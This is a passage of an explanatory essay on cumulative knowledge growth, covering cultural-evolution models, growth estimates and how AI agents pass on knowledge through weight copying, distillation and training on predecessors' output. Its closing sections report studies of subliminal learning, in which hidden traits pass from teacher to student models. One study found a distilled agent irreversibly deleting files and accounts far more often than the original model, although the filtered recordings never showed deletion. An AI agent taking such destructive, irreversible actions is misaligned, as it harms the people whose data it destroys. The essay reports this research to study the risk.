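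Feedback from knowledge to discovery does not guarantee growth either. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) represents a society's technology as one string of ones and zeros and the set of problems it wants to solve as another. The better the two strings match, the more effective the technology. If both strings have 100 digits and match at 90 percent, the society gains 90 units of resources and loses 10 for the digits that do not match, which leaves 80. It uses resources to change either string in the next generation, so a society with more complex problems and a good match can try more changes.

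Despite this feedback, the great majority of simulated societies ran out of resources, and open-ended growth was extremely rare. It required technology and problems to evolve together, with enough selection to keep them matched and enough random change to keep disturbing the match. If the problems had been fixed, resources could never have exceeded the length of the problem string, because a perfect match yields one unit per digit. This limit is directly relevant to agents in a virtual world with a fixed set of tasks.

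### Estimating p from the human record

Exponential curves are common in the history of science. The historian Derek de Solla Price found that the number of papers in many fields doubled every 10 to 15 years (cited in Mesoudi, 2011, *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*). The number of mathematics abstracts grew more slowly, by about 2.5 percent a year from 1868 to 1965, doubling about every 28 years. Price thought that every apparently exponential curve was the early part of an S-shaped one that would eventually level off, and later studies have found signs of this in some fields, such as the discovery of new species.

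Growth in the number of scientists could produce these curves, so they don't show that p was about 1 while they lasted. If the number of scientists grows by 5 percent a year and each writes as many papers as before, papers also grow by 5 percent a year, even if p is 0. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) makes the general point that a model which reproduces an observed pattern shows that its mechanism is sufficient to produce it, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

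Evolving Thoughts proposes that knowledge speeds up discovery by increasing the number of people. In its account, inventive people make up a constant share of the population, and their rate of invention never changes. Some inventions, like growing grain, let the population grow, and a larger population produces and preserves more inventions. Innovation therefore rises exponentially at first, then levels off as resources run short. In a simulation, the experimenter usually fixes the number of agents, so this feedback is absent unless someone pays to run more of them.

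A better estimate of p has to allow for effort. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). One of their cases is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued because the industry put far more people and money into them.

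These figures allow a rough estimate of p. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If that number stands for K, and if twice the effort gives twice the additions, then with constant effort the percentage growth rate would have fallen to an eighteenth of its starting value over that range, which makes p about 0.8. With that p, no losses and an initial gain of 10 per generation, a stock of 100 would reach 3,200 after 50 generations. This is far more than linear growth would give, but only a little over a quarter of the exponential figure.

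Returns to research look worse in drug development and farming. Thorstad notes that a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Because the same effort added fewer drugs as the stock grew, p is below zero, although stricter safety rules probably explain part of the fall. In farming, rich countries raised research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

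For human researchers working with constant effort, the evidence favours a p below 1. Some of this decline may arise because scientists have to spend years learning what is already known before adding to it, which a copied program does not. Thorstad accepts that this is one cause, but argues that the larger one is that researchers of any kind tend to make the easy discoveries first.

Over much longer periods, the human economy's growth has sped up. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), divides the past into eras of roughly steady exponential growth. He estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Each transition was short compared with the eras before and after it. Hanson thinks another speed-up is possible, perhaps because of intelligent machines.

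If growth had followed a single hyperbolic curve, p would have been above 1 throughout. Hanson's eras suggest that p was close to 1 within each era and that something else, such as farming or industry, then raised the growth rate. Both descriptions include population growth, so they are a poor guide to what a fixed number of agents would do. The data are also limited, since there have been only two jumps between these eras and nobody measured the economy before the first. A third jump is possible, but the record doesn't show that accumulated knowledge alone would cause one.

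### The objection to sustained acceleration

Thorstad criticizes the idea of an intelligence explosion, but the generational argument relies on a similar assumption about growth. Thorstad accepts that growth can accelerate for a time, but thinks support is needed for the claim that it would stay fast while intelligence rose by many orders of magnitude.

World population shows how such forecasts can fail. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 used a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026. The data from 1960 didn't show when growth would slow, and the actual population in 2026 was a little over 8 billion.

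Thorstad gives several reasons to expect something similar for AI. Ideas get harder to find, and chips, energy and factories have physical limits. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine tenths of a process can run infinitely fast but the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster.

The best reply is that research effort need not stay constant, so growth can be explosive even as research productivity falls. Thorstad concedes that some models of explosive growth already include this fall. If AI systems do the research, their discoveries can fund more AI researchers or make each one more productive. Suppose additions are proportional to K^0.8 for a given effort, as with transistors, and effort rises in proportion to K^0.3. Additions are then proportional to K^1.1, and growth is hyperbolic even though each discovery takes more work than the last.

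This reply rebuts the claim that harder ideas rule out acceleration, but it does not show that acceleration will happen. It assumes that effort keeps rising along with knowledge, and the bottlenecks apply to that rise in effort. Agents in a simulation, for example, cannot build their own chips. In terms of the six premises, the reply defends compounding by relying more heavily on resources.

Supporters of the generational argument could also give up the claim that growth accelerates and still predict large gains. In the examples without losses, the stock reaches ten times its starting level after 90 generations if growth is linear, 44 in the square-root case and 25 if growth is exponential. If a generation takes a day, all three reach that level within three months. The type of growth matters much more for claims about a thousandfold or millionfold increase.

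### One process, several curves

All of this assumes that K has a unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer. Suppose a population starts with 100 facts and its store grows by 10 percent per generation. Suppose also, as before, that each level of difficulty takes twice as many facts as the last, and that the agents take a fixed test and score K/(K + 1,000).

| Generation | Facts stored | Levels of difficulty gained | Test score |
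|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 1,083 | 3.4 | 52% |
| 50 | about 11,700 | 6.9 | 92% |
| 75 | about 127,000 | 10.3 | 99% |

The number of facts grows exponentially, the number of levels grows linearly, and the test score follows an S-shaped curve because it cannot exceed 100 percent. A report on any one column would be accurate, but someone who saw only the test scores might conclude that progress had stopped after generation 50, when the agents were still gaining levels as quickly as before.

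Real measures of cultural change differ in the same way. In Jansson's examples, scientific publications and transistors have grown at an accelerating rate, mobile phone subscriptions have followed an S-shaped curve, and acceptance of gay marriage in the United States has risen in a straight line for 50 years. The number of papers is an especially loose measure of knowledge, since two papers can report the same result and one can overturn a hundred others.

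Thorstad further argues against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that hardware can improve much faster than intelligence or performance. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

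That evidence also depends on the scale. Chess and Go programs receive Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. If a program gains 100 rating points a year, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a given earlier version grow exponentially. Neither scale is the true measure of skill at chess, so the linear ratings cannot show that ability itself grew linearly.

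The choice of measure can also change conclusions about causes. In many models, larger populations sustain more complex culture. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) replaced the usual definitions of complexity with one from the economist Herbert Simon, and population size then mattered much less. The paper adds that the available evidence cannot settle which definition is right. *Evolving Thoughts* goes further and questions whether anyone can count novelty objectively, because whether something is new depends on how finely one describes it.

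That doubt is a good reason to distrust comparisons between, say, the Stone Age and the present. It applies less to a simulation, where researchers can fix a set of tasks in advance and count how many each generation completes. They still have to decide how much harder one task is than another, and that decision can determine whether premise 3 holds. For Moore's law, p was about 0.8 if progress is counted in transistors but below zero if it is counted in doublings. Each doubling took 18 times as much research at the end as at the beginning, so the same effort added less as the stock grew.

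## Copying errors, population size and the cost of learning

In the growth equation, each generation loses a fixed fraction of its knowledge, and learning takes no time. Researchers who model human culture have found three things that slow the accumulation of knowledge: people copy inaccurately, a population may be too small to make up for the errors, and each generation has more to learn than the last.

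### Accurate copying and the rate of invention

Transmission fidelity is the share of knowledge that survives from one generation to the next. It matters partly because a group can't improve a skill it has lost. If a group has a 10 percent chance of losing a skill in each generation, the skill lasts 10 generations on average. At 1 percent it lasts 100, which gives the group ten times as long to refine the skill or combine it with something else.

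*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) compares the effect of more accurate copying with that of faster invention. Its model follows the skills and tools, or traits, of a whole group. The group starts with two of ten basic traits that people could invent from scratch. In each of the 5,000 events that follow, it invents another basic trait, combines two existing traits, modifies one, or loses one. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of these four outcomes between simulations, with losses making up 20 to 70 percent of events. The loss rate stands in for fidelity, since better copying means fewer losses. Less useful traits are more likely to be lost.

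They gave each simulated culture a single score for how many traits it had and how complex and useful those traits were. On its own, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in this score, the rate of combination 30 percent, and the rate of modification 10 percent. The rate of novel invention had no significant effect. Culture became cumulative only when losses made up at most half of all events, and there was a large jump as losses fell from 50 to 40 percent.

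The set-up partly guarantees these results. If more than half of all events are losses, a group must lose traits faster than it gains them, so a threshold near 50 percent was inevitable. A group that has all ten basic traits also has nothing left to invent from scratch, which limits how much novel invention can matter. Lewis and Laland found similar patterns with 20 basic traits, but that only raises the limit. Lowering the share of losses also automatically raises the share of creative events, a problem they dealt with better by varying the four rates independently. Loss was still the most important, although modification now mattered more than combination.

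The type of growth depended on how new traits arose, not just on how accurately they were copied. Lewis and Laland compared two mixes of events with the same 40 percent loss rate. When combination and modification made up half of all events, the number of traits grew exponentially. When they made up 30 percent, with more novel invention instead, the number levelled off. This is probably because only combination and modification could add traits once the basic ones ran out, and at 30 percent of events they could not offset the losses. The exponential result also assumed that a group with twice as many traits has twice as many events, which amounts to setting p = 1 in advance.

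Low losses also had a cost. When groups modified traits often and rarely lost any, they kept many poor variants alongside the good ones.

Other work also finds that fidelity matters, but it does not support one particular threshold. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85 percent, if social learning was already widespread. If most individuals started out learning alone, fidelity had to be close to 100 percent. In laboratory studies, chains of people pass on and modify objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that improvements are more likely to accumulate along these chains when participants can teach or talk to each other.

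### Henrich's equation

Inaccurate copying can still produce progress if enough people do it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a population of N people who each have some level of a skill, such as making arrows. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck, experiments or useful mistakes. The number α is how far the typical copy falls short, and β is how widely the copies vary.

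Henrich assumed that skill levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. The change in average skill then takes three steps to calculate:

1. The best of N people is, on average, β·ln N above the population's average, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. The typical copy falls α short of the best person, but the long upper tail raises the average copy by 0.577·β. The average learner therefore ends up α − 0.577·β below the best.
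3. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives

change in average skill = −α + β·(0.577 + ln N)

With N = 100, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the best person is 0.23 above average and the average learner is 0.17 below the best, so average skill rises by about 0.06 per generation. In the equation, this increase doesn't depend on the skill people already have, so it is the same in every generation and growth is linear.

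With fewer than about 31 learners, the best person's lead is too small to cover the copying loss, and skill declines. This threshold rises steeply with difficulty. If α doubles to 0.4, a population needs about 1,670 learners to keep improving. Well above the threshold, extra people help less and less, because the rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of N. With the original α, a million learners improve only about nine times as fast as 100.

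Variation between learners, measured by β, speeds up progress. If they all made the same mistake, β would be zero and each generation would be worse than the last.

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At one site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. Yet Tasmanian stone tools had improved somewhat. The model allows for both trends, because N can fall below the threshold for a difficult skill while staying above the threshold for an easy one. From an estimated population of 4,000, Henrich estimated that about 800 people were learning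 a given skill. In the example above, the harder skill would improve among 4,000 learners and decay among 800.

Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Several studies of hunter-gatherers have found no such relationship. *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill* (Andersson and Törnberg) cites against Henrich the example of the Angmaksalik Inuit of eastern Greenland, who numbered about 400 and made a harpoon with 36 parts.

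Contact with other groups might explain some of these exceptions. In *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, a simulated group of 200 people with occasional migration to or from a larger neighbour had as many tools as a much larger isolated group. Henrich always meant N to include everyone who learns from one another, wherever they live. But this makes the theory hard to test, since a small group with complex tools may have had contacts that left no trace.

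The logarithm depends on Henrich's assumptions too. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* describes an objection by Bentley and O'Brien that the result may arise only because skills follow an unusual distribution and learners strongly prefer the most skilled teachers. Henrich tried one other distribution, the logistic, and still found a threshold. Letting people combine ideas is a larger change. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, simulated populations develop separate sets of inventions and combine them when people migrate, and the number of traits rises polynomially with population size. Henrich's logarithm therefore describes many people trying to improve one skill, and we can infer little from it about how many different skills they could develop.

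### How fidelity and population size interact

In Henrich's model, the average copying loss, α, stays the same however complex a skill becomes. Andersson and Törnberg instead treated a skill as a set of parts that a learner has to get right together. If a learner copies each part correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance of copying a skill without error is 60 percent for a 10-part skill and 8 percent for a 50-part skill. In their simulations, the average copying loss therefore rises exponentially with complexity. They also varied how strictly learners choose skilled role models.

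Population size mattered a lot in groups of up to 10 or 20 learners and very little beyond that. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose all learners are equally accurate and copy the best of 25 people, who will be about two parts ahead of the average. The skill stops growing when the average copying loss is also two parts. At 95 percent accuracy, this happens when the best person's skill has about 21 parts. Copying the best of 10,000 people raises that limit to about 31. Improving accuracy to 99 percent raises it to about 108, even with only 25 people.

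Andersson and Törnberg describe the effect of copying fidelity as "commanding". With perfect copying, complexity would grow without limit in a population of any size. Choosing role models more strictly also helped, mainly when copying was accurate and groups were larger. But the best teachers are harder to find in a large, scattered population.

Their results resemble those of an experiment by Derex and colleagues, in which performance improved with group size up to about eight people and was slightly worse at 16. The findings suggest that Henrich's equation may overestimate the benefit of large groups, but this is only one experiment, and Andersson and Törnberg had to rescale its data to make the comparison.

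They also suggest how culture could grow past its limit. People might use some of what they know to copy more accurately, for instance by developing teaching methods or keeping records, and then use the extra capacity to improve copying again. This compounding would continue only if each improvement in accuracy made the next one possible, and Andersson and Törnberg expect further improvements to become harder as copying approaches perfection.

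### When learning uses up a lifetime

Even perfect copying takes time. Mesoudi argued that newcomers need more effort to learn inherited knowledge as it accumulates, and built two models to study the consequences.

The first replaces the fixed loss α in Henrich's equation with α times the skill the previous generation had reached. With the same numbers as before, learners gain about 0.26 per generation and lose 20 percent of the existing skill. Gains and losses balance at a skill level of 0.26/0.2, or about 1.3. Starting from zero, skill reaches nearly 1.2 after ten generations and then hardly changes. A million learners would raise the ceiling only to 3.6. This model is the p = 0 case of the growth equation with a constant percentage loss.

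Mesoudi's second model simulates individuals, each with 1,000 units of effort for a lifetime. Copying a trait takes 5 units, and trying to invent one takes 10, whether or not it works. Individuals have to learn traits in order, just as a student needs algebra before calculus. They copy first and use any remaining effort to invent.

About half of all attempts at invention fail. A typical member of the first generation has nobody to copy, so it can use all 1,000 of its units on 100 attempts and find about 50 traits. A member of the second generation uses 250 units to copy those traits and has 750 left, enough to find about 37 more. The third generation adds about 28. Once there are 200 traits, copying them takes all 1,000 units and invention stops.

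With these numbers, people would reach the ceiling sooner if inventing a trait took fewer units, but the ceiling would barely rise. Reducing the units needed to copy a trait would raise the ceiling in proportion, so at 2.5 units per trait, people could learn 400 traits.

Quality depends on whom learners copy. At each step in the sequence there are 100 alternative traits, of which only a few work very well. Mesoudi compared three rules:

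- Copying the best available trait at each step, from whoever has it, gave the best results.
- Copying everything from the most successful person did less well, because that person's poor traits came along with the good ones.
- Copying a random person did worst.

Under the second rule, making invention easier could lower the quality that a society eventually reached. A successful person could then invent several traits in one lifetime, including some bad ones, and everybody copied the whole set. Later generations built on the bad traits and could not go back to replace them. Mesoudi gives Newton's alchemy as an example of weak work that people might copy because of his great reputation.

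Larger populations did better, but only up to a point. When learners took the best trait at each step, the benefit stopped at about 100 people, because each step had 100 alternatives and that many people were enough for somebody to find the best one. When learners copied the most successful person, the benefit lasted until about 1,000 people. When they copied at random, population size made no difference. Adding people cannot remove the ceiling, because it comes from how much one person can learn.

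### What happens when knowledge makes learning cheaper

In other runs, Mesoudi allowed the costs of invention and copying to fall as knowledge grew. The starting costs were much higher, at 200 units per attempt at invention and 100 per copied trait, so at first nobody could learn more than about ten traits. If costs fell fast enough, knowledge grew slowly for a long time, then took off, and finally levelled off. Lower invention costs hastened the take-off more than lower copying costs did. When learners copied at random, knowledge never took off.

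Mesoudi had evidence that knowledge makes further invention easier. Chemists who discover a new reaction, for example, can use it to make many other substances. The evidence that knowledge also makes copying easier was weaker, because the inventions that help people learn a subject often come from outside it, as the printing press did for mathematics in the fifteenth century.

These runs levelled off because Mesoudi did not let either cost fall below 1 unit. At that minimum, people can learn roughly 1,000 traits, a hundred times as many as at the start. Mesoudi explains that without a minimum, learning would come to require no effort and traits would accumulate without limit. The ceiling therefore comes from the effort that learning takes, so how much effort software needs to acquire knowledge is central to the argument about virtual agents.

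But copying that took no time or effort would not by itself make growth exponential. Enquist and colleagues found that exponential growth also requires culture to make people more creative. Mesoudi's model also assumes that there is always another trait to find.

### The rising age of innovators

If learning is taking people more time and effort, scientists should need longer to become productive. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, examined the ages at which people did Nobel Prize-winning work or made inventions listed in histories of technology. Over the twentieth century, the average age rose by about six years, or eight after adjusting for field and country of birth.

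Jones estimated from American census data that about 40 percent of this eight-year rise happened because the population was getting older. The rest came from innovators starting later. Great innovators typically became active at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000, and they did not make up for the delay by producing more in later life. If a career used to last from 23 to 65, starting at 31 shortens it by about a fifth.

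The age at which innovators were most likely to make a major contribution also rose. Jones puts this age at about 30 in 1900 and nearly 40 in 2000, while Mesoudi's plot of Jones's later estimates shows 32 and 38.

Longer training seems to explain much of the delay. Innovators finished their doctorates later as the century went on, and in fields and periods where they finished later, they usually made their achievements later too. People whose training the world wars interrupted had to catch up before they could innovate. Mesoudi adds that British students learn mathematics in roughly the order it was discovered, and that even at master's level, at about age 22, they learn nothing from after about 1900.

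This evidence fits Mesoudi's account, in which people spend a growing share of their lives learning, but it doesn't prove that the amount of knowledge caused the delay. Universities might have lengthened degrees for other reasons, such as competition for jobs, which would also have raised the age of achievement. A later start also doesn't mean that science is close to a ceiling.

### Specialisation, teaching and compression

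People can reduce the burden of learning by dividing it among themselves. If five people each learn 200 traits in different fields, they know 1,000 between them. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* gives the example of a space station, which requires many kinds of specialist, none of whom could build it alone. Mesoudi's model has only one sequence of traits, so it leaves out this possibility.

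Specialisation raises a society's total knowledge but not the limit within each field. The society can keep learning only by opening new fields, and each needs enough people to keep its skills alive. The threshold in Henrich's example is about 31 people, so a population of 3,100 could maintain at most about 100 separate skills if nobody learned more than one. A discovery that combines two fields also requires somebody to learn enough of both, or two specialists to understand each other.

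Better teaching raises the limit within a field. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* argues that the time and effort needed to learn by low-fidelity copying limits what people can pass on, and gives open-heart surgery as a skill that nobody could pick up by casual observation. In Mesoudi's model, a teaching method that halves the time and effort copying takes doubles the number of traits people can learn. Each such improvement raises the number only once, so a society would have to keep finding more of them for its knowledge to keep growing.

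People can also leave out what they no longer need. André and Baumard point out that students learn the current state of a field, not its whole history. Arabic numerals replaced Roman ones and are more useful without being harder to learn. New knowledge therefore does not always add to the amount people must learn, especially when it replaces something worse.

In *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, Bryson distinguishes a culture's size, which is roughly the amount of information that people transmit, from its extent, which is the range of things that information enables them to do. For example, one society might teach by rote all of the almost one million sums of two numbers from 1 to 999, while another teaches the 100 sums of two single digits and a few rules for carrying. Both can add the same numbers, so their arithmetic has the same extent, but the second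 society has far less to teach.

Bryson argues that lifespan and other biological constraints largely fix a culture's size, so exponential growth in human culture must come from increasing its extent. The main evidence is a simulation by Simon Kirby in which each generation of agents learned a language from a limited number of examples. Learners might never hear an irregular form, but they could work out a general rule from a few cases. Over the generations, the language became more regular although the agents had not changed. A limit on learning can therefore favour knowledge that is easier to pass on.

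Compression is the best answer to Mesoudi's ceiling, because 200 powerful concepts may be worth more than 200,000 isolated facts. A limit on how much agents store therefore need not limit their capability. Kirby's simulation shows that compression can happen, but it doesn't show that compression can continue at a constant rate. If an agent can learn only 200 concepts in a lifetime and the extent of knowledge grows by 10 percent per generation, each concept must cover about 117 times as much knowledge after 50 generations. In arithmetic, discovering the rules greatly reduces how much people have to learn, but there may be no second reduction of that size. In science, the later start that Jones found suggests that compression, teaching and specialisation together have not kept up with the growth of knowledge.

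## How software agents pass on what they have learned

A trained neural network is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer can copy exactly in minutes, whereas people copy knowledge inaccurately and take years to absorb it. If agents inherited knowledge only by copying weights, premise 1 would be almost entirely true. But copied weights work only in a network of the same design, and they hold what one agent learned, not what its whole generation learned. Developers therefore also use slower methods, which lose some knowledge or take more effort.

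| Channel | What survives | What the newcomer spends | Capacity | Can it merge several predecessors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Everything, including mistakes | Almost nothing | Size of the network | Only if they have barely diverged |
| Distillation | Much of the teacher's behaviour, sometimes with unintended traits | A training run | Size of the new network | Yes |
| Training on predecessors' output | Common material better than rare material | A training run | Size of the new network | Yes, by pooling the output |
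| Watching predecessors act | Actions, but not the reasons for them | Time to watch | Working memory, or the weights if the agent trains on recordings | Partly, since examples may conflict |
| Notes, code and skill files | What the writer understood and wrote down | Search and reading, for every task | Nearly unlimited storage, limited working memory | Yes, if someone reconciles them |

### Copying one network

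A copy of a software agent has everything the original learned, even if nobody understands that knowledge. Hinton contrasts this with analog hardware, where knowledge is lost when the machine stops working unless a younger machine has slowly learned to mimic its outputs.

Suppose a network takes 10,000 hours of computing to train and one hour to copy. Training it and making a thousand copies takes 11,000 hours, while training a thousand networks separately takes ten million. But the copies share every error. If the original learned never to turn right at one junction in the maze, every copy will miss the prizes on the right. A new network needs its own 10,000 hours of training, but it starts from different random weights and may learn to turn right. If each new network has an independent 10 percent chance of that blind spot, the chance that ten of them all have it is one in ten billion. Real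 networks' errors are less independent than this because the networks usually train on similar data.

In Henrich's equation for human skills, progress depends on variation between learners. A thousand identical copies of an agent that all see the same things provide no more variation than one copy, so a large population of them may add very little to progress.

An exact copy of an agent knows only what the original knew, so at first it is the same agent running on another machine. If ten copies train in turn for 1,000 moves each, every one starting from the weights of the one before, the result is the same as one agent training for 10,000 moves. This may work well, but it is ordinary training and gives no reason to think that generations do better than one long-lived learner. Copies make a difference when they learn separate things at the same time and a successor benefits from more than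 one of them, which requires merging what they learned.

### Merging what many copies learned

Averaging weight changes, as Hinton describes, works best when the copies start identical and share their changes often. Suppose a network has only two weights, both equal to 1, and outputs their product, but the right output is 4. One copy learns this by raising its first weight to 4, and another by raising its second to 4. Both copies now give the right output, but averaging them makes each weight 2.5 and the output 6.25.

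If the copies average much earlier, when one has weights of 1.1 and 1 and the other has 1 and 1.1, the merged output is 1.1025, almost exactly the 1.1 that each had reached. Large networks have far more ways to produce the same behaviour with different weights, so copies that have learned separately for a long time are hard to average. Frequent averaging avoids this problem, but it requires the copies to exchange data constantly and keeps them too similar to explore in very different ways.

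Developers can instead train one copy on everything the others experienced, but new training may erase old skills. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns tasks one after another overwrites what it learned earlier. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent for virtual game worlds, lost some performance on other tests. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing in old examples, penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or adding weights for new ones. Each remedy requires more storage or computation, or limits how much the network can change.

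### Distillation and unintended traits

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns from the answers of an old one (the teacher), so their weights do not have to match. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) explains that the student can train on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer. At a junction, the teacher might assign 70 percent to left, 29 percent to right and 1 percent to turning back. These probabilities show that right was also a reasonable option and turning back was not, which a record of the teacher's choice would leave out.

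The student can be smaller than the teacher, and it can learn from several teachers at once. The same paper cites earlier work that transferred the knowledge of a large group of models to a single small one. Distillation can therefore merge what several predecessors learned, even when their weights cannot be averaged.

Students may also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues attributed this to shared starting weights, since training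 a student on almost any of its teacher's output moves it towards the teacher if both started from the same weights.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the test used the same instructions as training, but in 12.9 percent when the test had no instructions, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on.

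Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small model after adjusting all of its weights. They also found a far weaker effect between unlike models. They counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did. This happened in 97 percent of runs when teacher and student started from the same model, and in those runs the median rise in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, it happened in 19 percent of runs, with a median rise of under one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two other model families in tests with three animals. These results are compatible if transfer between unlike models is usually too small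 to notice.

A preference for wolves is harmless, but a bad habit could spread in the same way, and inspecting the training data would not reveal it. The experiments cover one step from teacher to student. Xie and Hu point out that researchers have not yet established whether such traits persist over several rounds.

### Training on predecessors' output

A new model can also train on text, images or recordings that earlier models produced, without access to their weights or probabilities. This works for any network design, and developers can combine knowledge from several predecessors by pooling their output. But rare knowledge tends to get lost. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of omitting it. A successor trained only on a sample that omits the fact cannot learn it or pass it on.

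Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term "model collapse" for the cumulative effect of training each generation of models on the previous one's output. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data. They trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

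In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that developers do not normally throw away old data. They trained generations of small language models on simple children's stories. In some runs, each generation's stories replaced the previous training data, and in others they were added to it. One small model's error score started at 1.82. It rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth when new stories replaced the old data, but fell to 1.74 by the fourth when they were added. The larger dataset explains only part of the gap, because replacing the data with sets of new stories as large as the accumulated ones still raised the error to 2.18.

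The error also depends on how a model generates its output. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the models favor their most likely words more strongly, which removes rare material faster, replacement raised the error to 9.85 by the tenth generation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in these experiments, so the data that prevented collapse did not have to come from people.

They explained the difference with a simpler model, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, every generation adds a full helping of error, so after n generations the squared error is n times what it was after one. If data accumulate, generation k supplies only one part in k of the training set. Its contribution to the squared error therefore shrinks to 1/k², and the total is

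1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the error after one generation. This never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. After ten generations, the error is ten times its first value with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

In the same study, accumulation worked less well for models that generated pictures of faces, which still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes arguments from other research that accumulation only delays collapse, or that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed.

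Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied what happens when nobody can tell real data from generated data. Their simulated learner estimates the average and spread of a bell curve from everything collected so far, and each new batch mixes the two kinds of data. They proved that the learner eventually reaches the right answer with any fixed share of real data, however small, but learning slows once more than half of each batch is generated. In a rough calculation from their model, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as many generations if 90 percent of each batch is generated, compared with ten times as many if the share is below half.

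Model collapse is probably a smaller danger for agents in a virtual world than for models that train on web pages. Each time an agent acts, the environment returns a new result that no earlier model generated, and a game score can help filter out bad examples. But avoiding collapse only preserves what the first generation had, so its successors still have to discover something new.

### Watching predecessors act

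In the DeepMind experiment with coloured spheres, an agent learned a route by watching an expert and kept the route in working memory. Watching takes as long as the demonstration, and the learner sees what the expert did but not why.

The missing reasons matter when the task changes. For *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu built 56 small text worlds, each in 16 versions with the same hidden rules but different layouts. The actions that solved one version worked in another at most 5 percent of the time, so a successor in such worlds has to work out the rules behind the actions.

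Agents can also train on recordings of their predecessors, which stores what they learn in their weights rather than in working memory. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found that this can pass on habits the recordings never show. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then recorded it doing harmless tasks such as writing reports. They removed every recording that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest. In a simulated workplace where it could have archived things instead, the student destroyed something irreversibly in 33.9 percent of episodes, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model and 11.2 percent for a student whose teacher had learned to choose reversible actions.

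Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit. The actions left in the recordings were milder than those of the comparison teacher, so a student that copied only what it saw should have become more cautious. The size of the effect also varied greatly. In a simpler test, three training runs of the same experiment produced destructive choices in 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 percent of trials.

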